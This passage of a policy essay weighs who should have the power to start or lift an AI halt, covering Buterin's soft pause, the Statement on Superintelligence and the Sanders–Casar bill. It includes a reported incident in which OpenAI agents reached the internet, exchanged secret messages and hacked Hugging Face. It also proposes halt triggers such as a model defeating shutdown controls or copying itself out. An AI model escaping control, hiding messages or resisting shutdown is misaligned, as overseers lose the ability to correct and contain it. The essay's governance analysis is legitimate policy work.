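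But government approval explains only a small part of why the IPCC is slow. An approval session lasts about a week, while writing and review take years. The UN panel saved much more time by publishing a shorter report without outside review. Governments could in principle approve a ten-page summary about AI every year, but they would have to meet on time and agree, and the deadlock over the IPCC's timetable suggests they might not.

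If governments don't approve a report, any of them can disown its findings without contradicting itself. The United States, for example, has approved nothing in either AI report. For now, this matters less than it seems. Approving IPCC summaries did not stop the United States from leaving the organisation. Approval seems to help mainly in treaty negotiations, and no AI treaty under negotiation depends on either report.

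If governments did begin to negotiate one, they could ask then for an approved summary and leave the scientists' own report unedited beside it. In the meantime, the UN panel could adopt a less risky part of the IPCC's procedure by inviting governments to comment on its drafts and publishing the comments with its replies. A government that thought a finding about safeguards was wrong would have to give its reasons in public and could not delete the finding.

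## Letting scientists order or lift an AI halt

The UN panel and the writers of the International AI Safety Report can warn governments about AI, but they cannot stop a company from training a model. Several proposals would create a power to do that, but only one of them requires scientists' agreement for anything.

### What each proposal asks of experts

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a "soft pause" that would cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. In *Vitalik's new article*, Buterin (2025) suggested that manufacturers fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies sign a permission every week. The signatures would cover every machine at once, so the bodies could not shut down one country's data centres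 and spare another's. According to Coinlive, his other main strategy was to hold the developers, deployers and users of AI responsible for harm.

At least one of the three bodies would need to be free of military ties, but none would have to be scientific. Diplomats could hold the power to withhold a signature, and scientists would then have only as much influence as the diplomats gave them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement gives scientists a larger role. It calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably"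 and strong support from the public.

Both conditions are necessary, but the signatories do not claim they are sufficient, so scientists could stop the ban from being lifted but could not lift it themselves. The Statement, a single sentence, leaves open who would measure the consensus. If 80% of AI scientists thought superintelligence was safe and 20% thought it would kill everyone, some people would call that a broad consensus and others would be horrified. The word "safely" also requires an action threshold, because scientists cannot agree that something is safe until someone has decided how much risk is tolerable.

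In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get the department's approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

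Scientists would sit on a board that advises the department. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from about three weeks before the bill's introduction, promises that the board's advice will be "independent", but the department would make the decisions. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered more systems than the final wording does. Politicians decided what the experts would look for, and no scientific discovery explains the change in definition.

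Scientific findings would probably matter more to another part of the bill, which bans any system with at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". One of these is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR's measurements cannot settle whether a doubling counts as "greatly". Reason also points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors had announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so their bill may outlaw systems that companies already use.

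| Proposal | What starts the halt | What ends it | Scientists' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's soft pause | Any of three bodies declines to sign | All three sign again | None specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition, by unspecified lawmakers | Unspecified, but not without scientific consensus and public support | Their consensus is necessary |
| Sanders–Casar pause | The bill becomes law | The new department has its staff and rules | They advise the department |
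| Sanders–Casar ban | The bill becomes law | Only another law | They advise the department |

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that designs better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. British lawmakers have their own bill, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

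### What happens when nobody agrees

Any rule about a halt has a default, meaning what happens if the people in charge do nothing or cannot agree. By default, AI stops under Buterin's scheme but continues under an ordinary treaty negotiation. Two calculations with invented numbers show how much the default matters.

Suppose each of Buterin's three bodies wrongly refuses to sign only 0.1% of the time. The hardware needs three signatures a week to keep running, or 156 a year. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 156 signatures is 0.999^156, or about 86%, so the chance of a mistaken halt within the year is about 14%.

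Now suppose that a halt requires the agreement of 195 governments, and that each independently blocks it 1% of the time. The chance that none of them blocks it is 0.99^195, which is also about 14%. The halt would fail about six times in seven, even if nearly all the governments wanted it.

Either result can occur without anyone being foolish or malicious. In each case a single refusal brings about the default, and there are many opportunities to refuse.

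The 14% chance of a mistaken halt assumes that the three bodies err independently, but bodies that read the same reports will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. If they always erred together, the chance would drop to 5%. Governments may not vote independently either. If they always voted together, a halt would pass 99% of the time. But a country that is winning the AI race has a standing reason to block a halt, and if it always does, the halt never passes, however the others vote.

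Letting the hardware run with any two of the three signatures would reduce the false alarms, but it would also make the hardware more likely to keep running when there is a real danger. Suppose each body would fail to notice a real danger 20% of the time.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Mistaken halt within a year | Real danger missed |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 0.016% | 10.4% |

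Which rule is better depends on how much harm a mistaken halt would do. The halt might last only a week, if the body that had refused to sign did so the next time. But even a week might seriously harm hospitals or power companies that relied on the hardware. They would want to know in advance which machines would be exempt.

American bills also have defaults. If Congress refused to pay for the Department of Artificial Intelligence, the Sanders–Casar pause would continue, since it ends only when the department has its staff. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the department with people who favoured lenient rules. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI, so construction would remain halted if Congress were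 deadlocked. These defaults will alarm people who want AI to continue as much as the need for 195 governments to agree alarms safety campaigners.

### How quickly experts could act

In the Ebola outbreak of 2026, the WHO's Director-General declared an emergency two days after laboratory confirmation. A small AI committee could probably act as quickly once it knew it had a decision to make.

An AI company might not notice a breach for some time, and a committee that depended on the company's reports could not act until it did. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet in July 2026 and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted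 sooner to prevent its models from hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The WHO had less of this problem with COVID-19 because it did not have to wait for the Chinese government to report an outbreak that doctors could see in their hospitals. When an AI system misbehaves on its developer's own computers, there may be no outside witness, so how quickly the committee could act would depend more on inspectors inside the company than on the committee's procedures.

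The IPCC's methods are far too slow for starting a halt, but they might suit the decision to lift one. During a long halt the most advanced systems would change much less, so a thorough assessment would stay current for longer. Governments would also have time to question it. One committee could decide within days whether to start a halt, and a separate one could later examine whether it was safe to resume.

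### Evidence that the public cannot inspect

An AI committee would rely for evidence on the companies it might have to stop, much as the WHO relied on China for evidence about the origin of the virus. At present those companies also decide how to act on their own findings. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It still planned to release the model broadly, initially limiting its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

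A company that reports something dangerous about its own product is more believable than one that reports nothing. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may take "critical" as a sign that the technology is powerful. OpenAI therefore had reasons both to play down the danger and to advertise the capability. An outsider cannot tell from the announcement which mattered more, if either did.

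Companies have also made promises about halting. Sanders's office lists pledges by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards proved inadequate, and complains that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to act on them. Whether this complaint is fair depends largely on whether the safeguards were adequate, which the companies assess themselves.

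The clearest example of evidence the public cannot inspect came in December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years' time, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

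They did not name any algorithm and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they restricted access to the research. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

The government's messages were hard to reconcile. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced the discoveries and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both notices can be true, since a significant threat need not be immediate. But *The world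 is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that markets fell into confusion, and that by the end of the week officials and the companies were coordinating to calm people down.

The secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing the methods would help criminals and hostile governments before banks and hospitals could switch. Neither company presented the findings as a reason to halt AI. But if a committee ordered a halt because an unreleased model could break important codes, the public would have to accept the order on the word of a company and a government that had decided together what to reveal.

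Anthropic was able to be much more open about earlier results. In July 2026 it published an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither result affected any system in use. Outside cryptographers could check the work for errors. The more dangerous a finding is, the less of it a company can safely publish, so the evidence for a halt is likely to be hardest to inspect when a halt is most needed.

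Outside specialists could examine secret evidence in confidence. A court or legislature might choose them for a national halt, but a worldwide halt would need reviewers whom rival governments trusted. The United States, for example, is unlikely to show Chinese scientists how to break codes in order to convince China that an American warning is true. The IPCC has not faced this problem because it assesses published research.

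### Disagreement without a track record

Experts disagree far more about the danger of AI than climate scientists do about the cause of warming. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the Sanders–Casar bill, told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, has long dismissed such fears.

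Scientists' estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary so widely that nearly everyone would find some high enough to justify action and others too low. Hardly anyone can therefore ignore the dispute. The UN panel's first report did not narrow the range, because it gave no probability of catastrophe.

People usually choose between experts by checking their past predictions, but there are none to check on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The WHO's advisers had seen SARS, influenza and several Ebola epidemics, and the IPCC's main forecasts have come true. Nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe, and a period without one provides little evidence about which experts are right.

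Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and an observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. Five years then pass without a catastrophe. The pessimist would have given this a chance of 0.98^5, or about 90%, and the optimist 0.999^5, or about 99.5%. The odds are now 99.5 to 90 in the optimist's favour, so the observer should put the chance that the optimist is right at 52%, up from 50%.

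Experts can also make smaller predictions that outsiders can check within months, such as how fast AI will take on longer tasks or whether a safeguard will withstand a determined attack. A record of these predictions would be useful, but experts who are good at predicting next year's models might not be good at predicting what a far more capable system would do. Incidents like the breach at OpenAI also provide some evidence about whether developers can control their systems, but not about how often a loss of control would end in disaster.

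A successful halt would make checking even harder. If nothing terrible happened, supporters would credit the halt, and critics would reply that there had never been any danger. Epidemiologists face the same argument after successful public health measures, but they can at least compare places that acted early with places that did not. That comparison would be impossible after a worldwide halt, because every country would have stopped.

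### Experts' interests and public opinion

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it, but they do not always defend those companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the Sanders–Casar bill, saying "we shouldn't be playing such games". Because he was arguing against his employer's commercial interests, his testimony deserves more weight on this point than a company spokesman's reassurance. It is still one person's judgement, and employees who sign a statement are not a random sample of their colleagues.

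The planned share sales make the problem worse. An adviser who owned stock in OpenAI or Anthropic could gain or lose a great deal of money from one vote. A halt on new models might help a company whose existing model was ahead of its rivals', so it would not be obvious which vote would benefit the adviser. Sanders and Casar call for independent advice, which would require rules about selling shares and about how soon a member could take a job in the industry. Scientists outside the companies may have a financial interest too, if their grants depend on concern about AI.

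The public clearly wants more caution about superintelligence, though this is not the same as wanting scientists to take charge. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (thezvi) reports that in a poll by the Statement's organisers, 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. A forum discussion shared in *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes the description of the status quo as "fast, unregulated development", which few people would find attractive, but a gap of 59 points is too large to be entirely due to wording.

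That poll did not show whom people would trust to enforce a ban. Pew Research Center asked a closer question in 2025, when it surveyed people in 25 countries about whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. People elsewhere thus had the least trust in the two countries with the most advanced AI. Pew asked only about countries and the European Union, so the results don't show whether people would trust a committee of scientists more.

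People's answers would probably depend on which scientists they imagined. Respondents to the King's College London survey trusted scientists who work in government much less than scientists in general. A body with the power to halt AI would look much more like government than like a university, even if many of its members were professors.

### The case for giving experts the power

The best argument for letting scientists order a halt is that one may be necessary before governments can agree to it. Governments at the IPCC have failed to set dates for three reports at six meetings in a row. They would find it much harder to agree within a few days to stop the world's most valuable technology, especially while President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If the danger is real and develops quickly, requiring governments to agree first would in practice mean not halting.

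A short halt is also easier to undo than a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a three-month halt, and the halt would halve the risk. The halt would then be worth ordering whenever the chance of catastrophe was above 0.2%. These numbers are open to dispute, but if they are roughly right, even a committee that raised many false alarms would be worth having.

The argument also meets Peter's condition that people must need to act together, because a company or country may be willing to stop only if its rivals do. Casar makes a simpler argument. He told reporters that relying on the companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

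This argument supports giving experts the power to begin a halt quickly. Once the halt has begun, governments have weeks or months to negotiate, so the need for speed no longer justifies letting experts decide for them.

### The case against

The people a halt would harm include patients waiting for treatments that AI might help to find. Casar himself hopes that AI will bring "medical breakthroughs". Computer scientists have no special claim to decide how many years of delay to accept for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe, because that is not a scientific question. A committee that could halt AI on its own judgement of what was too risky would be deciding this for everyone, which is a clear case of the expert/boss fallacy.

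Any of Buterin's three bodies could also abuse this power by threatening to withhold its signature until it got something unrelated, such as money or a change in a country's foreign policy. Because the signatures cover all machines, the body could not single out one country, but it could still threaten the whole world at once. Governments would therefore compete to place their own people on the committee, and loyalty might soon matter more than scientific skill in choosing members.

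The order might also not work. Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". A country that made its own chips could leave out the lock, and hardware already in use would not have one. If careful countries stopped while reckless ones carried on, the halt could make things worse. Casar acknowledged that, for reasons like this, some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the US government to seek such agreements but would not delay the pause until they were reached.

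Requiring scientific consensus to lift a ban creates a different problem. There are no past cases to settle the argument, so a determined minority of scientists could prevent a consensus for decades, and scientists with sincere doubts might well do so. Supporters of the Statement may reasonably regard this as prudent, on the grounds that nobody should build superintelligence while many experts expect it to be fatal. But a ban that a minority of experts could prolong indefinitely would need far more justification than a halt of a few months. The Statement's second condition, public support, cannot provide that justification, because the ban would stand even if the public overwhelmingly supported lifting it.

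### A halt that expires

A compromise would have governments agree in advance on the findings that should trigger a halt, and have experts decide whether the evidence supported any of them. If it did, a halt would begin at once but lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless governments voted to renew it.

Letting experts start a temporary halt but not extend it leaves most of the value judgements to governments and still allows a quick start. It also limits the damage from a mistake, because a halt that nobody could defend would expire on its own. Governments would consent to the rule in advance, as they do when they join the Montreal Protocol. The experts would have less power in this respect than the WHO's Director-General, who can extend his own temporary recommendations.

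Governments would do better to choose a trigger that inspectors can observe, such as a model defeating its developer's shutdown controls in an agreed test, or copying itself out of a secure computer. "A 1% chance of catastrophe" would be useless as a trigger, because experts' estimates differ so much that the choice of expert would decide the result. The precursor characteristics in the Sanders–Casar bill are a step towards an observable trigger, but a committee would still have to decide how much acceleration counts as "greatly accelerate".

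An observable trigger can become obsolete as AI changes. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, shows one way to update it. The bill defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar figure, and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, subject to approval by Congress, according to Congress Docket. The text on Congress.wiki also requires the secretary to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on the results of a testing programme, within 360 days of enactment. Elected politicians thus keep control of the rule, using evidence supplied by officials. An international version would need a way to make changes faster than treaty amendments usually allow.

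The WHO could only complain when China withheld data, but governments could agree to treat a company's refusal to open its records to inspectors as grounds for a halt. The company would then lose more by hiding bad results than by sharing them. Committee members should also publish their votes and as much of their reasoning as security permits, because some would be tempted to skew a finding that could stop an industry, either for or against a halt.

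The expiry date is the weakest part of the plan. Even if the danger were real, countries that wanted to resume could wait for the halt to expire, much as a few governments have got their way on the IPCC's timetable by continuing to disagree. A halt that needed to last a year would need three renewals. If governments renewed a justified halt 80% of the time, the chance of getting all three would be 0.8^3, or about 51%. A longer first period would help, but it would also make a mistaken halt last longer.

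Requiring consensus to renew a halt would be much worse, because any one government could end it. A two-thirds vote would avoid that, and governments could also require a majority of the countries with large AI industries, as the Montreal Protocol requires separate majorities of developed and developing countries. But if that group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so either could end the halt alone. Without the separate majority, the many countries with little AI of their own could impose a halt on the two with the most, and those two would probably refuse to join the agreement. Requiring a year's notice for withdrawal would at least prevent a member from lawfully escaping a 90-day order by leaving.

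Dividing the power this way is better than giving all of it to scientists or waiting for every government to agree, at least for short halts. It would not suit a permanent ban, which governments should have to adopt and defend as law. It also cannot begin yet, because governments have not agreed on a trigger and no international body has the right to enter an AI company and examine its unreleased models. A government that wanted to keep the option of a halt could start with that right of inspection, which would be useful even if nobody ever ordered a halt.
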